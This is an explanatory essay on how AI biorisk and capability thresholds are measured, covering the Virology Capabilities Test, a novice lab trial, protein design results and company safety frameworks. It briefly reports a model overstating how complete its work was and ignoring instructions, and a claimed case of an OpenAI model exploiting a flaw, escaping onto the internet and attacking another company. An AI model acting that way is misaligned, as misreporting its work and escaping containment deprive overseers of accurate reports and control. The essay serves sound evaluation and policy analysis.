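Laboratory scientists rely heavily on *tacit knowledge*, know-how that they pick up from practice and colleagues and seldom find in textbooks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well AI can supply it. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test covers standard methods, and SecureBio left out material it considered too hazardous.

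Sixty-eight virologists submitted more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed them without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. For a human comparison, SecureBio gave virologists questions on the subjects they said they knew best, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was already better than the median virologist.

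Specialists averaged 22.1% in their own subjects, which may cast doubt on the questions. SecureBio explains that each official answer is what a few virologists agreed on, and that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying this consensus. Models have learned from papers, patents and online forums across the whole field, so their answers resemble the pooled opinion of many specialists. This is an advantage in an adviser, but it also fits Daniel Litt's argument that models can reach high scores through breadth of knowledge. In a few cases the models consistently disagreed with the official answer, and SecureBio could not be sure that the experts were right.

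The VCT measures advice, not laboratory work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, says the test measures risk-relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

### Why experts expected a longer wait

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would match the top score among five teams of virologists, a harder target than the average virologist's score. If team scores follow a bell curve, the best of five will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. The median forecast was after 2030, but tests in April 2025 showed that o3 had already reached that level.

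The respondents were well qualified. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the institute tested the teams only after it had collected the forecasts, so respondents had to guess the human score as well as the speed of AI progress. Some of their error may have come from overrating the virologists, as SecureBio had also done.

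Another likely reason is that few virologists had tried the models at work. SecureBio asked some VCT participants whether a model that matched them on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but all said they did not use language models in their work.

### The novice trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether AI advice would help people with almost no laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

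Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together modelled the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

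Only four people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with five who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

Parry and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these figures. The last column of the table shows the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
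|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The superforecasters came closest to both success rates but still expected AI to double the number of people who finished.

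The virologists made a different mistake by predicting that nearly a third of beginners would succeed without AI, although they expected the smallest relative benefit from it. People who have worked in a laboratory for years may forget how hard the basic steps were to learn. Experts may therefore have gone wrong partly by overrating virologists in the survey about the written test and beginners in the survey about laboratory work.

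The evidence that superforecasters are better at this kind of question is weak. The virologists' median came from only 17 people, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time. Superforecasters also did worse than AI experts on the AI questions in the institute's 2022 tournament.

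### What the trial could and could not detect

The trial is much better evidence about how many beginners finish than about how much AI helps them. With so few successes, the 95% confidence intervals are about 3% to 14% for the internet-only group and 2% to 13% for the AI group. The virologists' forecasts were far outside both. But for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet-only group's, Hong and colleagues report an interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which contains all three of the forecast ratios in the table. The results are therefore compatible with AI having more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three-quarters.

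Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the group without AI. Active Site had planned for many more successes, assuming rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Its researchers were more optimistic than the median forecaster. At the success rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other outcomes in the trial favoured AI:

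- In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.
- The AI group had more people reach 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across four tasks.
- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

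The result for growing cells just missed statistical significance among all participants, but was significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions. Both calculations tested only for a benefit from AI, which is an easier standard to meet than the usual test for a difference in either direction. Hong and colleagues also chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Together, the results make a modest benefit more likely than none, but they don't establish one.

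Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. In METR's programming trial, by contrast, developers still believed that AI had saved them time after it had slowed them down. Failed experiments in the biology study may have made bad advice easier to notice.

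### Bad advice as well as unskilled hands

The simplest explanation for the two surveys is that the VCT tests written troubleshooting, while the trial tested beginners' hands-on lab work. A model can give excellent advice about a failed experiment but be unable to show someone how to hold a pipette or recognise a healthy cell. That explains part of the gap, but later research suggests the advice was also often wrong.

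*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio and RAND. The researchers read participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing anything by hand. Computers should be good at making that choice because it depends on comparing sequences.

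The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Many of them had in fact requested several options, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis gives this breakdown for the AI group:

| Stage of the DNA task | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to use AI | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
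| Used the right materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Only 29 of the 56 people started with a workable plan, and 41% of those 29 succeeded at the bench. More people failed because they chose the wrong materials or method than because they could not carry out a workable plan. The success rate among all 56 was 21%, which would make poor bench skills look like the main obstacle if everyone were assumed to have started with a workable plan.

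If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right ones with the right method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, it suggests that a model's advice could raise success rates considerably without improving anyone's manual technique.

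The VCT failed to predict the trial's result partly because it did not test practical work. It also left out some of the trial's desk work, since its questions cover troubleshooting in virology and exclude general molecular biology. The experts who wrote the questions knew which details mattered and described them in technical language, but beginners often don't know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Most VCT questions include a picture, yet 40% of the AI group in the trial never uploaded one.

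### Old models, beginners and trained users

The most obvious objection to relying on the trial is that its models are out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly worded questions. Test scores have also kept rising. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's June 2026 model beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four knowledge benchmarks.

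Only another trial could measure whether better answers from AI lead to better results in the laboratory. After learning the 2025 results, forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of little more than one person in a group of 77. The forecasters agreed surprisingly closely, given how imprecisely the first trial had measured the success rate. They may have overcorrected, since they made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how many failures had come from mistakes that a better model could avoid.

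A second objection is that the participants were beginners, and a trained biologist could ask AI better questions and spot its bad answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that even basic university training might increase the benefit of AI. Active Site found no sign that people with more biology experience gained more from AI, but it had deliberately recruited people with very little experience, so it could hardly have detected this effect.

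Inexperience cannot be the whole explanation, because beginners can gain a great deal from AI on digital work. The same review cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Participants in both studies were novices, so the nature of the work probably explains much of the difference in results. But the models and tasks also differed, and it is easier to improve accuracy on a set of questions than to help someone complete a project lasting weeks.

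Trained scientists also seem to get less help from AI with laboratory work than with desk work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers used AI heavily but benefited less from it in the laboratory. This supports a limited version of the objection, that the VCT is a better guide to how well AI can advise experts than to how well it can teach beginners, but that even an expert needs more than good advice to do an experiment.

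Research also requires choosing the next experiment. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, without the laboratory's conclusions, and asked what to do next. The best agent, using GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

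The score of 41% is hard to interpret on its own. The criteria reflect the laboratory's decisions, and other choices might sometimes have been just as good. On the VCT, 44% was twice the experts' average, so 41% on a different test could be above or below what a typical biologist would score.

### How the results changed estimates of danger

Experts in the first survey thought a model able to match the best virology team would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. By the time of the second survey, o3 had met that condition. Yet the second panel's median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The panels and exact definitions differed, but this forecast was far below the 1.5% the first panel had expected. People may give a test result more weight while it is hypothetical than after a model has achieved it.

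The trial result moved forecasts only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasts moved more when Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat in which AI gave a large benefit, with 25% of the AI group succeeding compared with 5% of the other group. The median then rose to 0.7%.

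A small change was reasonable. In an essay published by METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors considers the result good evidence that the risk from AI in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. But the same author warns that such trials can underestimate a model, because participants may be slow to learn to use it and other people may later build better tools around it. The trial also tested only the danger of a beginner gaining laboratory skills, not the help AI might give a team of experts.

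### Results checked in the laboratory

Researchers can also have AI design something and then test whether it works. This avoids two weaknesses of the other methods, because nobody has to write an answer key in advance and the result doesn't depend on how well a beginner follows advice.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, tested whether GPT-6.2 could design small proteins that attach, or *bind*, to a chosen target, as many drugs do. The model designed the proteins' three-dimensional shapes for five targets by reasoning and writing code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for every target.

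An 11% success rate can be useful because, as in mathematics, many attempts can make up for a low success rate when they are easy to repeat. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests ten designs for one target has about a 69% chance of finding at least one that binds. In practice, some targets are harder than others, so the chance would vary.

The result is weaker evidence that a general model can replace specialised ones, because specialised models turned GPT-6.2's shapes into sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and selected the candidates for testing. The success rate was also below the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, although different targets could explain some of the gap.

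GPT-6 models did better when they started from proteins that already worked. In a second round of tests, they redesigned the target-binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. This is an easier problem because the original antibody provides a working example.

OpenAI also reported computer-based scores, which were more favourable to its newest, unreleased model. On MotifBench, a benchmark for designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of that model's designs met the criteria, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. The laboratory designs for the five targets came from GPT-6.2, which scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the benchmark, so the unreleased model's lead still needs to be confirmed in the laboratory.

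Anthropic had reported higher success rates in August. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) reports that Claude produced working designs for 14 of 15 targets, and that about 22% to 35% of its designs bound to their targets. Claude ran specialised models that protein designers already use, with the help of a long prompt explaining how to conduct a design project. Horsman sees the advance in Claude's ability to coordinate these tools, not in any new understanding of proteins, and thinks it could let people who are not protein designers do this work.

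The two companies' success rates therefore measure different combinations of general model, specialised tools and human instructions. Laboratory tests can show that a protein binds, but not how much each of these contributed. Binding is also only an early step towards a useful drug. AI can design a working protein even if it cannot yet teach someone to make one, so these results, which did not depend on beginners doing the physical work, are compatible with the novice trial.

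## How safety thresholds use scores and expert judgment now

Companies must choose safeguards for each new model before releasing it, so they cannot wait for researchers to reconcile AI's high scores on the virology test with the weak results of the novice trial. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that links safeguards to capability thresholds, but none of these policies defines the thresholds as test scores.

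### What the thresholds describe

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took its present form in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from April 2026. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate compliance document, which it summarises in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different levels of safeguards, and the looser level is for vetted users.

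| | AI research | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | Lower: models "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make known weapons. Upper: models "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that new weapons require | Upper tier: models carry out operations "completely and autonomously" |
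| OpenAI | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer. Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or a comparable speedup | High: meaningful help for novices in making known threats | Critical: models develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many well-defended systems without human help |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates", or models can "fully automate the work of any team" that improves AI | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds "expected harm at severe scale" | Enough help with major attacks to add the same scale of harm |

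A *zero-day exploit* is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

These descriptions are closer to real achievements than to scores, so they are relevant but hard to apply. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold covers a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", so no one can find that a model has crossed it until the acceleration has happened. For earlier warning, the company also sets *alert thresholds*, which use test results and expert assessments to flag that a model may soon reach a critical level. If staff decide the model is still far from that level, they may change the alert threshold. Under Anthropic's version, the company can find that a model has crossed the threshold when it expects a doubling of progress, not only when it observes one.

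Experts also disagree about what OpenAI's Critical threshold means. In July 2026 Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that an OpenAI model had exploited an unknown flaw, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. He argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) thought Critical might require a more serious kind of flaw, such as one giving deep control of an operating system. OpenAI's definition can support either reading because it refers to "many" hardened systems without giving a number.

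At Anthropic, the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision on a risk report that staff have drafted. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rival models pose much of the same risk anyway. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, makes recommendations, senior leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it.

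### From a rule-out to a judgment

Automated tests work best while models are failing them. Suppose evaluators initially see a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous skill. A model with the skill would pass their test 95% of the time, and a model without it only 5% of the time. The result then changes their estimate as follows:

- the model fails: the chance falls to 1.3%
- the model passes: the chance rises to 83%

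If models then improve at the test itself, so that even those without the skill pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the estimate only from 20% to 21%. These figures are invented, but they show why a company can rely on a cheap test for years and then suddenly need another kind of evidence.

In October 2024 Anthropic similarly stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring an overall argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

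The biology results for Mythos 5.1 show both stages. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's mark of 0.80. It also scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the expert average that Anthropic uses as its mark. Anthropic applied the safeguards for the lower biological threshold because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed it, though it did not claim to know this.

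For the upper threshold, Anthropic relied much more on people. In *red-teaming*, experts try to misuse a model under controlled conditions. Biology experts who did this with Mythos 5.1 rated its help at a median of 2 out of 4, which means it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given a model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist.

In another exercise, five teams used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant-disease specialists and three had general microbiologists, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from which kind of team. This suggests that the model can replace some ordinary expertise, though five teams is a very small sample. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not replace the scarce specialists in its definition, because the model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment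 and made mistakes that only an expert would notice.

In August, OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about cyberattacks. Based on early tests of an unreleased model, Astra, and assessments by experts, it announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the tests had taken place over the previous few days, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. People were already using Astra internally before the announcement, and OpenAI paused any of that work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

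### Mythos 5.1 and AI research

Anthropic's assessment of AI research ability depends even more on judgment. Anthropic did not run its automated research tasks on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. The most important evidence was the opinion of staff who had used the model extensively in their daily work. They did not think it was close to replacing them, especially the more senior staff. They found that the model stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored important instructions.

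Anthropic also used two numerical measures. On its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, Mythos 5.1 scored 162, slightly above the previous leader, Claude Opus 5, which scored 160.7. That fitted the recent trend, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 158 to 169. Epoch AI measures progress of 14 points a year on its similar scale. At that rate, the interval covers about nine months of progress, so a recent acceleration could easily go undetected.

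The other measure, CoBench, tests whether a model can use Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date to diagnose a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. It also scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suspected that a quirk of the test explained the lower score, and gave more weight to the staff's judgment of which model was better.

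In spring 2026 Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive an earlier model, Mythos Preview, made them compared with having no AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about four times. Anthropic has also described a March poll of 130 research staff, probably the same survey, in which the median answer was about four times the output. Yet the company estimated that AI had less than doubled its overall rate of progress.

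Those two estimates can both be right, because research also needs computing power and time for experiments. Suppose AI multiplies researchers' output by u while the other inputs stay the same, and that progress depends on output raised to a power a:

- progress multiplier = u^a
- u = 4 and a = 0.3: 1.5 times
- u = 4 and a = 0.5: 2 times
- u = 4 and a = 0.7: 2.6 times

The same survey answer can therefore fall above or below a doubling, depending on the value of *a*, which nobody has measured well. The answer may also be too high. METR, whose trial had shown how badly programmers can misjudge AI's effect on their own speed, told Anthropic it suspected the staff had overestimated their gains.

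Even an accurate survey would not settle the matter, because Anthropic measures acceleration against the old pace of progress. Suppose progress would have fallen to half that pace without AI, but AI doubled it. Researchers would benefit enormously, but progress would only be back at its old pace, and Anthropic clarified in July that this would not cross the threshold. In the same revision, it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

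Anthropic (2026) had already expressed similar doubts in February, when it wrote that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company believed that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It had also become less confident that the risk was low, because its most concrete tests had saturated and there were early signs of acceleration. Its measures of acceleration lag, so they could miss a very recent change.

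### Anthropic's 26% estimate

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs, rather than rely on general impressions. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's own research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The estimate uses Epoch AI's automation levels, which run from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from high-level instructions while a person supervises. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how people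 and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned its level. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none of it was fully autonomous.

With a sample of 15,000 tasks, chance error is small, but Claude supplied both the evidence and the grades, so two Claude models may agree because they make the same mistake. Anthropic's staff had found that Mythos 5.1 exaggerated how complete its work was, and a grader with that tendency might give AI too much credit. Written records could add to this bias, since an AI agent leaves a detailed log while a researcher may make the crucial decision in an unrecorded conversation.

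However, Claude probably did not greatly overrate every kind of task. If Anthropic graded February's work the same way, a grader that often mistook human-led work for AI-led work could hardly have produced that month's figure of less than 1%. Borderline tasks are a bigger worry, because there may be many more of them now. If tasks on the border between collaborating and leading contributed 15 of the 26 percentage points, a stricter grader would report 11%. People could check this by grading a random sample without seeing Claude's answers. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data so they can monitor such figures.

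Anthropic's threshold concerns AI replacing all its researchers or doubling the pace of progress, so a larger share of AI-led work would not cross it by itself. The share is more useful as an early sign, and a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is a reason to reassess often, even if the exact figures are wrong.

### Forecasting what a company will decide

Outsiders have found these decisions hard to predict. OpenAI raised its biological and chemical rating in 2025, an outcome to which the median forecast in the AI Digest survey had given only a 30% chance. One such surprise does not prove that the forecast was bad, but it illustrates the difficulty of predicting a company's decision, which forecasts of test scores do not involve.

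A company can raise a risk level before it knows that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI did so in July 2025, when it began treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it would help a novice cause severe harm. Let c be the chance that a model really crosses the threshold during the year, and q the chance that the company raises the level anyway if none does. If the company also recognises every real crossing, then

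- chance that the level rises = c + (1 − c)q

With c at 20% and q at 40%, the chance is 52%. Someone who considered only the model's ability would have said 20%. The rules can also change during the forecast period, as they did when OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. A rise in a company's risk level is therefore evidence about its caution as well as its models, so it is a poor way to score forecasts of ability alone.

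### Marks above the level of real specialists

Companies can choose a pass mark that most specialists would miss. Anthropic, for example, uses a test in which models predict how RNA sequences will perform and then design new ones. It compares the models' scores with those of 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. A model reaches the first mark by beating 75% of these people on average, and the second by beating the best of them.

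The second mark also depends on how many people took the test. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of 57 people will average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.5 for the best of ten. Testing more people would therefore make the mark harder to reach, even if neither the skill nor the danger had changed. Mythos 5.1 passed the first mark, and one of its eight attempts beat the top person at predicting performance.

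One reason to require high scores is that models often do better on tests than in real work. On the virology test, Anthropic set the mark at the experts' average, and models have passed it so easily that the result no longer helps to distinguish them. Setting the upper biological threshold above ordinary expertise also makes sense because a well-funded group can already hire ordinary specialists, so a model adds most if it replaces people the group could not recruit.

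That defence is reasonable for well-funded groups but not for a person working alone, who has no specialist to ask. Anthropic's lower threshold covers that person, and the company has already applied the safeguards. A very high mark does more harm if a company treats a model's failure to reach it as reassurance. Anthropic describes its RNA test as "necessary but insufficient" evidence of design ability, and it based its final decision on Mythos 5.1 more on the weaknesses experts found.

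### The company's stake in the answer

A company that judges its own model may face delays and costs if it decides the model has crossed a threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risk, but nobody outside OpenAI tested its ability to improve AI. The essay calls for independent bodies to decide whether models have crossed thresholds. Another critique, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the framework relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, responded to Anthropic's newer assessment of AI research with the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

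Companies can reply that their staff know the most. Anthropic's researchers use a model on real projects, while METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind argues that its own progress is good evidence because outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into speeding up AI research than it does. Staff may also err on the side of caution, because if they overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR suspects, their answers make a threshold look closer than it is.

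OpenAI's announcement about Astra shows that a company can reach an inconvenient conclusion. METR's outside check also supported Anthropic's decision. METR found Mythos 5.1 better than public models but below expert level on tasks that required open-ended judgment, and thought it probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. But METR did not test compliance with Anthropic's threshold, and much of its evidence came from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. METR published another assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research on 5 November, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026).

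These replies show that staff judgment is valuable evidence, but not that the company should be the one to weigh it. The conflict of interest is greatest when managers turn staff impressions into a verdict, for example by deciding that a fourfold gain in productivity means less than a doubling of progress. Anthropic's rules require a full outside review only if the company concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold and also withholds important information from the public report. If the company wrongly concluded that a model had not crossed the threshold, it would not have to commission the review most likely to correct that mistake unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for one.

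### What public rules require

Governments have largely built on the companies' policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarise the results when they release a new model, including how much outside evaluators were involved. It leaves developers to choose their own capability thresholds.

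The EU's rules are more specific about evidence. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers and combine model evaluations with other information about the risk. The evaluations may include benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies, and the code asks for scientific rigour and, in most cases, independent outside evaluators. It does not specify what score counts as dangerous, or which evidence should prevail when benchmark scores and expert judgment conflict.

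The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four. Automated AI research is not on the list, although it can contribute to those risks. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Companies therefore still write most of the standard they apply to themselves for automated AI research, the threshold with the least reliable tests.

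## Which evidence should trigger a threshold

A company or regulator usually has to decide on safeguards before anyone knows whether a model has crossed a threshold. How likely a crossing must be to justify acting depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed crossing.

### When to act

Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous skill. F is the loss from a false alarm, in which a developer adds unneeded safeguards. M is the net loss from a missed crossing, which is the harm that safeguards would have prevented minus the burden of adding them.

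- expected cost of acting: (1 − p)F
- expected cost of waiting: pM
- act if pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability that the AI has the skill reaches 10%. If the two are equally bad, the developer should act at 50%. Someone who waits until they are 95% sure is in effect treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss.

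People will disagree about F and M even when they agree about the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes this point about audits, where some people worry more about needless burdens and others about missed dangers. A company also bears the full burden of a false alarm but only part of the harm from a miss. If M is nine times F and the company counts only a tenth of M, its own bar rises from 10% to 53%. That is a good reason for a public body to set the ratio, or at least for companies to publish the one they use.

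### Combining a score with a panel's verdict

In an illustrative example, evaluators estimate before testing that there is a 20% chance a model has the skill, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The model then passes a benchmark that models with the skill pass three times as often as models without it, so the odds triple. A panel of experts who have not seen the score says "not yet". Panels say this half as often about models with the skill as about models without it, so the odds halve.

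- before testing: 0.25, or 20%
- after the benchmark: 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, or 43%
- after the panel: 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, or 27%

If the bar is a 10% probability, the developer should add the safeguards even though the experts said "not yet". Waiting would be justified only if their verdict lowered the odds almost sevenfold, from 0.75 to 0.11.

Multiplying the two effects is correct only if the signals are independent, so that among models with the same true ability, the score would not help anyone guess the panel's verdict. This fails if the experts already know the score. What matters then is how often they would say "not yet" about a model that had passed:

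| How the experts treat the score | "Not yet" if the skill is present | "Not yet" if it is absent | Effect on the odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They have not seen it | 40% | 80% | × 0.5 | 27% |
| They have seen it and lean on it | 10% | 40% | × 0.25 | 16% |
| They have seen it and distrust all such scores | 80% | 90% | × 0.89 | 40% |

Experts who rely on benchmark scores usually say "yes" after a model passes, so a "not yet" from them probably means they have found a serious problem. Experts who dismiss every benchmark say "not yet" about almost any model, so their verdict barely changes the estimate. The panel may also have already taken the score into account when it concluded that the original odds should halve. Tripling the odds for the pass would then count the benchmark twice. In that case, the correct odds are 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, a probability of about 11%.

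All four answers are above 10%. But if a miss were only four times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act only above 20%, so at 27% or 40% but not at 16% or 11%. Evaluators can avoid most of this confusion by asking the panel for a probability before and after showing it the score.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, object that many thresholds rely only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios. They propose a more general method, which combines evidence in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of linked variables in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the ones that feed into it. If evaluators drew an arrow from the benchmark score to the panel's verdict, for example, they would have to state how much the score influences the verdict. But in AI, those probabilities often come from the same experts.

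### Four designs

A working rule also has to assign the burden of proof. The next table compares four designs on 100 invented models, 20 of which have the skill. As in the example above, the benchmark passes 90% of the models with the skill and 30% of those without, and the panel has not seen the score. In the last design, experts can lift the safeguards only with strong evidence that the skill is absent. They lift them for half of the harmless models that passed the benchmark and, wrongly, for 5% of the dangerous ones.

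| Design | Who bears the burden of proof | Missed crossings | False alarms | Total cost if M = 9F | Total cost if M = F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | Nobody, because the pass mark decides | 2 | 24 | 42F | 26F |
| Expert panel alone | Whoever says the skill is present | 8 | 16 | 88F | 24F |
| Score as tripwire, experts confirm | Whoever says the skill is present | 9.2 | 4.8 | 88F | 14F |
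| Score triggers safeguards unless experts show absence | Whoever says the skill is absent | 2.9 | 12 | 38F | 15F |

The ranking of the designs depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is no worse, having experts confirm what the score suggests gives the lowest loss. For a dangerous skill, that design is one of the two worst, and putting safeguards on all 100 models without testing any of them would give a lower loss (80F).

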